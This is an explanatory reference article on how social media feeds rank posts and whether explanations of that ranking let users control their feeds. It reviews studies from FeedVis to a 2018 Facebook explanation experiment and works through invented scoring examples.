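# Whether explanations of social media feeds give users control over them

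## How a feed is ranked, and what an explanation would have to do

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). On the large platforms, software called a ranking algorithm scores the posts available to each user and puts them in order. The order matters because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan cites this figure in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute to show why ranking has so much effect even when users choose whom to follow.

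The companies that run these feeds explain them in help pages about the whole system and in menus on individual posts, which give a reason for showing that post. They also offer feed controls, which are settings and buttons for changing what the ranking shows, such as "Not interested". Some laws now require explanations, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law that obliges online platforms to be transparent and offer users choices. Whether any of this lets people change what they see depends a good deal on how the ranking works.

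### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

A platform may hold billions of items, and running a heavy statistical model over all of them for every user would take far too long, so the platform first narrows them down with a quick, rough filter. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), moderation happens before this step, so the platform removes whatever breaks its rules and then picks candidates from the rest.

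Platforms fill the pool differently. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the main Facebook system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model keeps about 500 of them. X mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from the whole network. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, who compared five platforms in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that half of X's pool comes from sources the user never opted in to. They write that TikTok's For You feed doesn't use the user's friend network and looks for videos similar to those the user has already watched.

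A post filtered out at this stage never gets a score. If someone wonders where an old friend's posts have gone, the filter may have removed them, and a "why this post?" button won't help because it appears only on posts that reached the feed.

Statistical models then estimate how likely the user is to do various things with each surviving candidate. Meta says Facebook's feed ranking uses more than 100 prediction models, which cover actions such as liking a post, commenting on it, sharing it and lingering over it. Some predict unwelcome actions, such as hiding the post. Narayanan reduces the logic to one question that most large platforms try to answer: how did users similar to this one engage with posts similar to this one?

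Ranking systems use a record of what people did before, which contains explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is a deliberate statement of preference, such as tapping "like" under a recipe. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a preference, such as spending forty seconds watching a video of a kitchen fire before scrolling on. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) counts search queries as explicit signals and even ignored items as implicit ones.

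Implicit signals are far more plentiful than explicit ones. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. YouTube's engineers said in 2016 that they trained on what people watched instead of on the thumbs-up button because there was so much more of that data. Narayanan objects that such signals capture reflexes. A user may dwell on an angry video and regret it an hour later, but the prediction that they would dwell on it was still correct. So a feed can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be far from what they would ask for.

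Even a single prediction has many inputs. For predicting whether a user will like a recommended post, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the user's recent likes on the same topic, their likes for the same author over three months, the rate at which other people like that author's posts, and the current time. Only the first two are about the user's own taste. Many systems also represent users and posts as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where similar items are close together and no dimension is labelled "funny" or anything like it. X has gone further in this direction than most, writing in its January 2026 description of its algorithm that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and now relied on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. An explanation like "because you enjoy comedy" therefore has to be translated from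 a calculation that contains no such statement.

### The score

The predictions still have to become one number, because a list needs one order. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × P(like)) + (w₂ × P(comment)) + (w₃ × P(reshare)) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight that the company sets for how much the action counts. Actions that suggest annoyance get negative weights. Narayanan uses leaked documents to reconstruct Facebook's 2018 formula, which has roughly this form but also adjusts for how close the user is to the person posting.

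Take two posts, with invented numbers throughout. One is a cousin's holiday photo. The other is a neighbour's complaint about parking charges.

| Predicted action | Holiday photo | Parking complaint | Weight at first | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 | 5 |
| Reshare | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

With the first set of weights the photo wins narrowly:

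- Photo: (1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.29
- Complaint: (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.06) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.27

Now the company decides that comments matter more and raises that one weight from 2 to 5:

- Photo: 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35
- Complaint: 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.45

The complaint moves to the top, as it would at any comment weight above 2.5, where the two posts tie. The user's behaviour and the predictions have not changed.

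Real platforms change their weights like this. Narayanan reports that Facebook's formula at first counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and that the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. Twitter kept its weights in a separate file because engineers needed to adjust them so often. When Narayanan wrote *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the company had already updated the file once since releasing the code.

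According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's code, the ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will take a given action. X published the current weights in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports, and a rumour soon spread that one report against a post cancels 468 likes. The figure comes from dividing the report weight (234, counted as a negative) by the like weight (0.5), which wrongly treats the weights as exchange rates between things people have already done. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge to have a noticeable effect. A one-in-a-thousand predicted chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, and a 47 per cent predicted chance of a like adds about the same amount back.

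The score does not fully determine the final order. Facebook breaks up runs of the same type of post, then mixes in recommended posts, and adds advertisements last. On X, by JOPR's reading, a second post from the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps less than half. If the neighbour in the example already has one post higher up, the first of these discounts lowers the complaint's score from 0.45 to about 0.28, and the cousin's photo, at 0.35, ranks above it again.

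Some adjustments have nothing to do with the viewer. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents that describe "heating", in which staff push a video into For You feeds until it reaches a certain number of views.

### Two kinds of explanation

A generic explanation describes how the feed works in the same words for every user. An example is a help page stating that posts of more predicted value to you appear higher up, which is generic despite the word "you" because everyone sees the same text. A user-specific explanation gives one user a reason for one post, such as "you liked similar videos".

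*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) starts from the fact that users often do not know why they are seeing certain items. A generic explanation can be correct and still leave them not knowing, even if it is very detailed. Narayanan notes that Twitter's 2023 code release did not let anyone work out why a given tweet reached a given person, because the company had to withhold the trained models and the behavioural data for privacy reasons.

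User-specific explanations have a different weakness. The score combines dozens of predictions, each with its own inputs, but the message on the screen has room for perhaps one reason. A faithful explanation names what moved the post up the ranking, and a true statement can fail to do that. If the user has liked posts about parking before, "You liked similar posts" is a true statement about the parking complaint. But the like term supplied only 0.05 of the complaint's 0.45, and the photo would have scored much higher on likes alone. "You often comment on posts like this" is much closer to faithful, since the comment term supplied 0.30.

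The faithfulness of an explanation has to be judged against a particular comparison. Suppose a feed ranks a complaint above a photo because it predicts that the user will comment on the complaint. That prediction explains why the complaint ranks higher. If the user wants to know why the complaint ranks higher this week but didn't last week, the explanation is that the company changed a ranking weight, and no fact about the user explains the change. A short label under a post rarely makes clear which comparison it is meant to explain.

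### Five conditions for control

The yardstick here is this reference's own and does not come from any law, company or study. An explanation helps a user control a feed only if all of these hold:

1. The user finds the explanation.
2. The user understands it.
3. The explanation is true, which for a single post means faithful.
4. It points to a control that changes the feed.
5. The change lasts.

An explanation gives a user control only if all five conditions hold. If each held for four users in five, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third of users (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real proportions have to be measured, and the conditions are surely not independent, but the calculation is a reason to be wary of reading too much into a high figure for any single condition.

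The third condition affects the fourth because an unfaithful explanation can lead a willing user to change the wrong behavior. A user who believes that liking similar posts put the parking complaint at the top will stop liking them, which removes at most 0.05 from the complaint's score and leaves it ahead at 0.40. The fourth condition also rules out placebo controls, which make users feel in charge but change nothing.

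The effect of a user's feedback may not last, since Meta describes "Show more" and "Show less" as temporarily changing the ranking score of a post and of posts like it. If pressing "Show less" halves the complaint's score, to use another invented figure, the score drops from 0.45 to 0.225 and the photo ranks first. When the effect wears off, the next similar complaint scores 0.45 again, unless pressing the button also changed what the models predict. Implicit signals may meanwhile counteract the request, because a user who asks for fewer complaints but still stops to read each one provides evidence both for and against showing them.

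These are conditions for an explanation to lead to control, not for control in general. Users can understand how a feed is ranked and still be unable to change it, and they can also have control over it without that understanding.

A user may understand a feed but be unable to change it. Someone who has followed the parking example knows why the complaint is on top but can't change the weight given to comments. They could stop commenting on such posts, but the prediction also uses the behaviour of similar users, who will keep commenting. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe this as normal on the big platforms, where people can usually neither inspect nor change the ranking's priorities and can only send signals and hope the feed responds.

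Users can also control a feed without an explanation of how it is ranked. Facebook has a "Following" option that shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, and leaves out recommended ones. A user can tap it knowing nothing about predictions or weights, and the order of the feed changes at once. Unfollowing an acquaintance doesn't require that knowledge either. But these users have no way to judge the trade-off, such as whether a milder step would have removed the posts they disliked and kept the recommendations they liked.

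When understanding a feed does help users control it, it mostly helps by showing which controls are worth using. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", and Narayanan concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the system what they did not want. Someone who saw only the button could not have known how much it counted. But Twitter could have changed the weight the following week, making this advice out of date.

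## Users learn that their feeds are filtered, 2000 to 2016

When Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, researchers had spent several years testing what happens when a recommender system, the software that suggests films or books, explains its suggestions. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl noted in 2000 that many of these systems gave no explanations, and they tried some out for the film recommender MovieLens. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) reports that an explanation naming the user's favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, although people varied a lot in how they responded.

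Persuasion is a limited test, since someone who picks a film for its star may still dislike it. Carenini and Moore's 2001 study of house-hunting had the same limitation. Arguments tailored to what a person cared about, such as location, made people more likely to choose a house, but the researchers had no easy way to find out whether anyone would have enjoyed living there.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005) used a test that separates persuading from informing. A reader rates a book from the explanation alone, then rates it again after trying it (in the study, by looking at online reviews instead of reading the whole book). If the first rating is 6 out of 7 and the second is 3, the explanation persuaded the reader to overrate the book by three points. If both ratings are 3, the explanation informed the reader accurately but did little to sell the book. Averaging the gaps can hide errors, because one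 reader who overestimates by three points and another who underestimates by three average out to zero. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked how closely the two ratings correlated, and Tintarev and Masthoff later used the absolute size of each gap, which would be 3 for both readers.

### Seven aims that conflict

An explanation might have purposes other than persuading and informing. *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2007) lists seven possible advantages. The first two columns below show these advantages and their definitions from Tintarev and Masthoff's 2012 paper. The third column gives invented examples based on the parking complaint from the previous section.

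| Aim | What the explanation does | How it might look on a feed post |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains how the system works | "You often comment on posts like this" |
| Scrutability | Lets users tell the system it is wrong | The same line with a button marked "Stop assuming this" |
| Trust | Increases confidence in the system | "We never use your private messages" |
| Effectiveness | Helps users make good decisions | "A long complaint about parking charges" |
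| Persuasiveness | Convinces users to try or buy | "Everyone on your street is talking about this" |
| Efficiency | Helps users decide faster | "Parking, two-minute read" |
| Satisfaction | Makes the system easier or more pleasant to use | A short, friendly version of any of these |

Tintarev and Masthoff advise designers to choose their main aims before building or testing, because serving one aim can harm another. Amazon's line about what other customers also bought is transparent about where the suggestion came from, but it gives a shopper little information about the product. "It is a funny comedy" helps someone choose a film, but if the system picked the film because similar users had liked it, the line is true without explaining how the system works. Persuasive explanations lead to worse decisions when the item is a poor match. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what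 users think of the process once they see it. An explanation that covers every feature of an item slows users down.

Pleasing people and helping them decide can also conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments, three on films and one on cameras, and analysed results from 174 participants. They expected people to judge items better when descriptions of the items' features were tailored to their stated tastes. Overall, tailoring made those judgements worse, though it may have pleased people more. In the second film experiment, participants declined to guess how much they would like a film 15.2 per cent of the time with tailored descriptions, against 4.3 per cent with untailored ones. But the experimenters chose the films at random, so the descriptions did not explain any algorithm's choice. How well a faithful user-specific explanation would do remains an open question.

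### What Facebook's feed left out

Of the seven aims, scrutability is the closest to control, because a user who can correct a system has some say in what it shows next. But users must know the system exists before they can correct it. A film site presents its suggestions as suggestions, whereas Facebook's feed looked like a list of whatever friends had posted.

Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014), in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*, describe a party, attended largely by professors and others with doctorates, where almost nobody knew that Facebook filtered the feed. A prize-winning professor of medicine asked why it would do that. The group's early survey work suggested that fewer than a quarter of regular Facebook users knew about the filtering, and that even fewer knew how to affect it. Even users who knew about it could not tell whether a new setting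 or an update to the algorithm had changed their feed, because the setting might take some time to have an effect and Facebook kept updating the algorithm in the meantime.

Members of the same group built FeedVis, a Facebook application that displayed a person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues used it in interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015). According to Social Science Space, the study took place between April and November 2013. The researchers set quotas so that participants roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, although 21 of the 40 studied or worked at the University of Illinois.

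The interviewers needed to find out whether people knew about the filtering without revealing it. They asked each participant to imagine a friend called Sarah who shares a post with all her friends, and then asked whether that post would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five people, or 62.5 per cent, did not know that Facebook filtered anything. They believed that their feeds included every post from their friends and the pages they followed, and that they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or did not log in often enough.

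The other 15 had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material for a feed to show it all (some had done both). Three had learned of the filtering from outside sources such as news articles. Facebook already had a help page on how the feed chose posts, but the paper doesn't mention anyone learning from it.

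Participants who knew that an algorithm filtered their feed opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about seven times for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, and they pointed to the statistics that Facebook gives managers on how many people each post has reached. Everyone who knew had used a setting to adjust their feed, but so had 19 of the participants who didn't know. Only six participants had never used one, and all six were unaware of the filtering.

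Forty people are too few to estimate how many users nationwide were unaware. A larger Pew Research Center survey, reported by Fortune (2018), instead asked people how well they thought they understood the feed. About 14 per cent said they understood it very well and 32 per cent somewhat well, while a fifth said they didn't understand it at all. Only 14 per cent thought ordinary users had a lot of control over it.

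After the questions, the FeedVis interviewers showed participants two columns of posts from the past week or less. The left column held everything their friends had posted, with the hidden posts on a white background, and the right column held only what Facebook had put in the feed. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at how much longer the left column was. One compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*.

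Eleven of them also realized they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others had decided that a friend did not feel close enough to share things with them, which is where the paper's title comes from. Nineteen of the 40 participants, including some who had known about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry, and the absence of posts from close friends and family upset people most.

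Much of this anger faded as people read through what Facebook had hidden. A lot of it was exchanges between friends, such as birthday wishes, and by the end 21 participants had come to appreciate the filtering. FeedVis then let them say what they would change. When it grouped their friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed, participants moved 43 per cent of the friends to a different group. When they sorted 20 sample posts into "shown" and "hidden", they changed only 17 per cent, or three or four posts each. They had much stronger views about people than about individual posts, so a button on a single post would have been a clumsy way to get what they wanted.

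### What they did months later

Two to six months later, Eslami and colleagues emailed the participants to ask whether they were more satisfied with the feed and whether they had changed how they used Facebook. Of the thirty who replied, twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen were using feed settings for the first time, mostly the choice between "Top Stories" and "Most Recent", which showed posts in chronological order. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends online. Some now liked fewer posts because each like would affect what they saw later, while others liked more posts or visited a friend's page in the hope that the friend would reappear in their feed.

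Three people used Facebook less, and one of them stopped altogether because she felt that the company had lied to her. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 of the 30 and lower for six. The paper also reports that 83 per cent changed their behaviour in some way, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that nine people reported no change in usage.

The study had no control group, and its evidence on behaviour is self-reported. The ten people who did not reply may have been the least interested. If none of them had changed anything, the share who tried to influence their feeds would fall from 70 per cent to just over half, which would still be large for a single visit to a laboratory.

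The researchers did not measure the feeds again, so we don't know whether users' efforts worked. People who switched to "Most Recent" could see the new order, but those who liked a friend's posts to bring that friend back into their feed had only an impression of whether it worked. Facebook also kept moving the "Most Recent" setting, and having to search for it again was one reason people gave for using the site less.

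### Ten theories of the feed

In the same year, Rader and Gray asked Facebook users in a survey whether they believed that the News Feed showed them every post their friends created. *Understanding User Beliefs About Algorithmic Curation in the Facebook News Feed* (2015) analyses the explanations that respondents wrote in their own words. They held a wide range of beliefs about why posts appeared or went missing, and these beliefs gave them different reasons to act. Rader and Gray point out that the effects could spread through the whole system, because the algorithm uses users' behaviour as input and also limits what they can respond to.

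Mistaken beliefs can lead people to use a working control on the wrong target. Eslami and colleagues cite research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because other users' likes pushed them up the feed. Bucher (2016) studied 25 ordinary users through tweets and interviews and concluded, much as Rader and Gray did, that people's ideas about Facebook's algorithm help to shape the algorithm itself.

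Researchers call such informal accounts folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* explains the idea with a 1986 study of home heating. Some people think of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature, while others think of it as a valve that lets in more heat at a higher setting. Someone with the valve theory will turn the dial to 30 degrees to warm a cold room quickly. With an ordinary on-off system, the room warms no faster and then gets too hot, even though the thermostat is working properly.

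In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) identified ten folk theories of the News Feed. They interviewed 40 users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of the algorithm's output. These were probably the same interviews as in the 2015 paper, which also had 40 participants and a footnote saying that later work would discuss the participants' theories. If so, the second paper does not replicate the first, because both draw on the same group of people.

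One of the ten was the "personal engagement theory", which co-author Karrie Karahalios listed in a talk, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017). It holds that liking and clicking on someone's posts brings more posts from that person. One participant quoted in the 2015 paper thought a post needed a certain number of likes or comments before Facebook would show it widely, and another thought a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends. A third believed the feed had limited room, so unfollowing one person would let another appear.

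Some of these guesses were quite good, since Facebook's predictions do use both a user's past behaviour and other people's reactions. But none of the guesses covered how much weight each factor gets.

Before seeing the displays, participants who didn't know their feeds were filtered explained a missing post by their own scrolling or by something about the friend. Once they saw the two columns, they began to ask what rule the software was following. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* calls such visible hints of automation "seams" and reports that users who saw them could quickly develop theories and made plans based on those theories.

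A theory formed quickly can still be wrong, and the two columns showed only the results of filtering. Suppose a user sees that Facebook has hidden nine of an old friend's last ten posts. The user seldom likes that friend's posts, hardly anyone else does either, and the friend posts only text. Any of these facts could explain the hidden posts. If the cause is the user's lack of interest, the user should start liking the posts. If it is the posts' unpopularity, one person can do little, and if it is their format, the friend should add some photos. The columns don't show which explanation is right. FeedVis could prove that a feed was filtered and gave some clues as to how, but it did not provide a faithful explanation of any single post.

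### How much to explain: an experiment on grades

If showing people the results leaves them guessing, the obvious remedy is to explain how the system works. Earlier research gave mixed evidence on whether explanations make people trust a system more. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested this in an online course, using grades instead of a feed.

The idea came from a university class in which some students had harsher markers than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor released both the original and the corrected grades.

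Kizilcec studied 103 learners who had submitted an essay for their classmates to mark. An algorithm combined the marks into a final grade, correcting for classmates who marked too harshly, too generously or inaccurately. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to one of three versions of the page that reported the grade. The first showed the grade with a statement that it came from peers. The second added a generic explanation, a few sentences on how the algorithm made these corrections. The third also included user-specific details, listing the individual marks and how the algorithm had adjusted them to reach the final grade.

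On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if the grade they had given their own essay was more than two points higher than the grade they received.

| Version of the page | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
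|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did when they saw only their grade. Explaining the procedure eliminated this difference, but showing the individual marks brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should explain neither too little nor too much, and that explanations matter mainly to people who did not get what they expected.

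The averages leave some doubt about the first part of that conclusion. Each is based on about 17 people. The gap changed by 1.18 points between the first version and the second, but only 0.70 of that came from greater trust among disappointed learners. The other 0.48 came from lower trust among the rest. Kizilcec treats that group's attitudes as unaffected by the explanation, and with so few people the difference may be chance. The trust score also includes a question about understanding, which an explanation might raise directly. Learners said they understood the grading better with the second version than with the third, which contained everything in the second and more. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade.

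Two of Tintarev and Masthoff's aims, transparency and trust, clearly conflict here. The most transparent version of the page produced the least trust among the people with a reason to look closely. A company that chose its explanations by how much trust they produced would have dropped the individual marks, the only part that let a learner check the result.

It is unclear how far this applies to feeds. A course grade arrives once and matters a good deal, and the learner has a firm idea of what it should be. A feed delivers hundreds of posts, few of which matter much. The learners also saw the explanation on the same page as their grade, whereas a feed user may have to open a menu to find one. Kizilcec does compare the two cases, on the grounds that many people misunderstand how each system works.

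The finding about disappointment seems the most likely to apply to feeds, although people do not always notice when a feed fails to meet their expectations. The 25 unaware participants in the FeedVis study firmly expected to see everything their friends posted, and they did not notice that Facebook left out some of those posts every day. An explanation aimed at people who are puzzled by their feeds would have missed them. The finding about trust has less bearing on control, because the learners had no setting to change. A feed user who trusts the ranking more after reading about it might have less reason to adjust it. Studies from 2019 onwards test trust in explanations on feeds themselves.

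### Belief and evidence by 2016

By 2016 these researchers were fairly hopeful. Eslami and colleagues wrote that users clearly benefit from knowing that an algorithm selects their posts, and probably from knowing how. They wanted designers to let people take an active part in the filtering, which they thought would make users feel they could influence it. In the folk theories paper, the researchers were more cautious. They warned that making the automation visible could complicate an interface, but thought it might also make the interface easier to use.

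The hope rested mainly on FeedVis. Participants spent one to three hours in a laboratory, looking at posts by people they knew while an interviewer asked what they thought. Discovering that Facebook had hidden a brother's posts or a friend's bad news gave them a personal reason to change their settings at home. A help-page paragraph stating that Facebook ranks posts by relevance conveys the same basic fact without that personal experience. Eslami and colleagues themselves had doubts about such text, noting that users often don't know that help pages exist, that the pages contain too little to educate anyone, and that the algorithm used too many factors (close to 100,000 at the time) for a full account to mean much.

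Kizilcec had tested randomly assigned written explanations, but on learners who could do nothing about their grades. None of these studies gave a written explanation to only some feed users and then compared what the two groups knew or did. An experiment published in 2018 made that comparison for generic explanations of Facebook's News Feed.

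## The 2018 Facebook experiment on generic explanations

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) reported an online experiment in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*. They objected that people who call for transparency tend to describe the results they hope for, such as users making informed choices, and seldom specify what a company would have to write or show to get those results. So the researchers tested how several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed each affected what people believed about it.

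All of the explanations were generic. Some gave the motivation behind the system without describing how it works. Others described what goes into the feed and what comes out, or how the ranking gets from one to the other. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni and colleagues, 2018) describes the study as crowdsourced, meaning that it recruited participants online, and lists its measures as awareness, correctness and accountability. Questions about bias and control fit best under accountability.

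The explanations helped with some judgements more than others. The table puts the outcomes as questions that a participant might ask.

| Question | Did the explanations help people answer it? |
|---|---|
| How does the feed work? | Yes, all of them |
| Is it biased? | Yes |
| Can I control what I see? | Yes |
| Is what it shows me correct? | Less |
| Does it behave sensibly? | Less |
| Does it behave consistently? | Less |

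Every version of the explanation raised awareness, including the text about the company's motivation, so a company can apparently make people more aware of its ranking while disclosing very little. Some of the gain may also be recall. A person who has just read that the feed takes account of likes can agree a minute later that likes matter, but may not remember it the next time they open Facebook.

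### Judging the rule and judging the result

The split makes sense because a generic explanation describes a rule, and the questions it helped with are mostly about the rule. A participant who reads that the feed favours posts that people are likely to comment on learns something about how the system works. They may suspect that it favours arguments over holiday photos, which relates to bias, and they can see that their own comments probably influence the feed, which relates to control.

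The same sentence is much less helpful for judging whether the feed correctly ranked the neighbour's parking complaint above the cousin's photo. The participant would need to see both posts, know what the system had predicted about each, and decide what "correct" means. The company would count a high prediction as correct if the user went on to comment, but the user would consider the order wrong if they would rather have seen the photo. Consistency is even harder to judge, because someone would have to compare how the feed treated similar posts over days or weeks, and the company may change the weights during that time.

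FeedVis, by contrast, let participants see what the ranking had left out, but they had to guess the rule. A better explanation would presumably give both. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) proposes more detailed explanations than the general one Rader and colleagues used, such as a visual display of a model's parameters, so that users can detect a biased model and become suspicious of odd results. But more detail can also lower trust, as it did in Kizilcec's experiment on grades, although the disappointed learners who saw the detail may have had good reason for distrust.

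Even a plainly stated rule can be hard to judge. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people usually decide whether a rule is reasonable by asking whether it makes intuitive sense, but organisations often value machine learning because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition. They conclude that people who want to know why the rules are what they are need an explanation of how the model came to be built, as well as of the model itself. For a feed, that explanation might cover who decided that comments should count for more, what they hoped would happen and what they found when they tried it. With that information, a user could disagree with the decision, whereas a user told only that comments count learns just that someone made one.

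### Deciding whether you have control

Rader and colleagues found that the explanations helped people determine *whether* they could control what they saw. A participant could determine this by concluding that they had no control, so the result does not mean that the explanations made people feel in control, let alone gave them control.

Some users already feel in control without much reason. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a participant in Elkhart, Indiana, who insisted "It's up to me what I see", because people choose whom to follow. Another, in New York, thought friends had more power over the feed than the algorithm did. The article concludes that participants like these probably overestimated the control that they or their friends had. A good explanation might well reduce the Elkhart participant's sense of control, and a survey that only asked people how much control they felt would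 record that success as a failure.

Rader and colleagues studied people's beliefs and judgements, and did not record whether they later hid posts, changed a setting or liked different things. The FeedVis follow-up did ask about behaviour, and Eslami and colleagues reported more active use of Facebook and a stronger feeling of control. But the follow-up was small, and without a control group it can't isolate the effect of the tool. Rader and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence about cause, but only for beliefs and judgements.

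Of the five conditions for control, the experiment bears mainly on understanding. The researchers gave participants the text, so the experiment could not show whether they would have found one on their own. Participants had no practical way to check whether an explanation of Facebook's ranking was true, and reading it changed no settings. The result is still useful because users' understanding was in doubt in 2018, and the experiment showed that a generic explanation could improve it. It did not show whether people came across such explanations outside an experiment, or what those explanations contained.

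### What Facebook explained on its blog

By then Facebook had been publishing explanations for years. In August 2013 it launched a series of blog posts called News Feed FYI, which it said would highlight major updates to the ranking and explain the thinking behind them (*Announcing News Feed FYI*, 2013). That stated aim comes close to what Selbst and Barocas later asked for. The researchers who ran the 2018 experiment had already studied how the blog explained the ranking in *Explaining the News Feed Algorithm* (Cotter, Cho and Rader, 2017).

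That month, Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking at Facebook, told reporters that the median user had about 1,500 potential stories a day and that Facebook put about 300 of them in the feed. Readers could learn from this that about four in five available stories did not appear on a typical day. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* recounts that he also explained why old stories sometimes moved back up and said that each post received a score, which depended partly on how the user had reacted to earlier posts.

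Many users probably never saw the series. Few FeedVis participants had learned of the filtering from outside sources, though some of those interviews took place before August. Facebook also put the series on its blog for businesses. Ordinary users had little reason to look there, unlike the manager of a shop's page, who might want to know why fewer customers were seeing its posts.

*Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies the parts of an interface that refer to ranking, advertising or moderation by their placement, the effort they take to use, how specifically they refer to a decision, and what they let the user do. A post on a business blog does poorly on all four as an explanation for ordinary users. It is outside the feed, readers have to look for it, it covers updates rather than individual posts, and readers who object to an update can't reverse it. Facebook first put ranking information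 directly into the app in March 2019, as *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) announced, and that information concerned individual posts.

The wording could also be evasive. Nieman Lab's *Are you a low-quality web page?* (2017) quoted a statement that if Facebook determined a post might link to a low-quality page, "it may show up lower in people's feeds". A publisher has to guess what Facebook counts as low quality, how certain the company must be before it acts, and how much lower the post will appear. The statement tells users that Facebook judges linked pages as well as posts, but it doesn't help them work out what is missing from their feeds.

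The day before that article appeared, news had begun to emerge that Facebook was experimenting in at least six countries with moving almost all non-promoted posts out of the main feed and into a separate "Explore" feed, which was harder to find. People in those countries could have understood every sentence about scores and signals and still not have known why their feeds had suddenly changed. The experiment changed which posts were eligible for the main feed, and an explanation of how Facebook ranks the eligible posts would not cover that.

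The explanations also left out the weights in Facebook's 2018 formula, which the public knows from leaked documents. Even years later, researchers had to look well beyond official accounts to describe feeds accurately, which ordinary users won't do. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* draws on dozens of documents about Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube, including patents, academic papers, leaked designs and company blog posts.

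### Two objections to explaining the algorithm at all

One could respond that Facebook should simply have written better posts. Two well-known criticisms of transparency suggest that this would not have been enough.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate secrecy, most people's lack of training in reading code, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how humans reason. A law could force a company to disclose its code, and a good writer could help people who lack the training, but neither would remove the mismatch. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes why the mismatch is so hard to remove. A learned model's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent values, and people may be unable to comprehend the full criteria behind its decisions. That leaves open what kinds of explanation are possible.

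Burrell's objection, however, applies fully only to the learned models in a feed, which supply the predictions. People at the company choose the weights. Nobody can give a short and complete account of why a model put the chance of a comment at 6 per cent instead of 4. But "we raised the weight on comments from 2 to 5 because we wanted more conversation" is a plain sentence that would explain why the complaint overtook the photo. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan makes the broader point that a lot is known about how feed algorithms operate, though people often assume they are black boxes too complicated to understand.

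A proposal for "design explanations", summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, similarly argues that people can better evaluate a system's output if they know its goals, values and built-in priorities. This may even improve on Rader and colleagues' result for correctness. A user who knows that a feed is designed to get comments can identify the standard used to rank the parking complaint and reject that standard, but still won't know whether the prediction for that post was any good.

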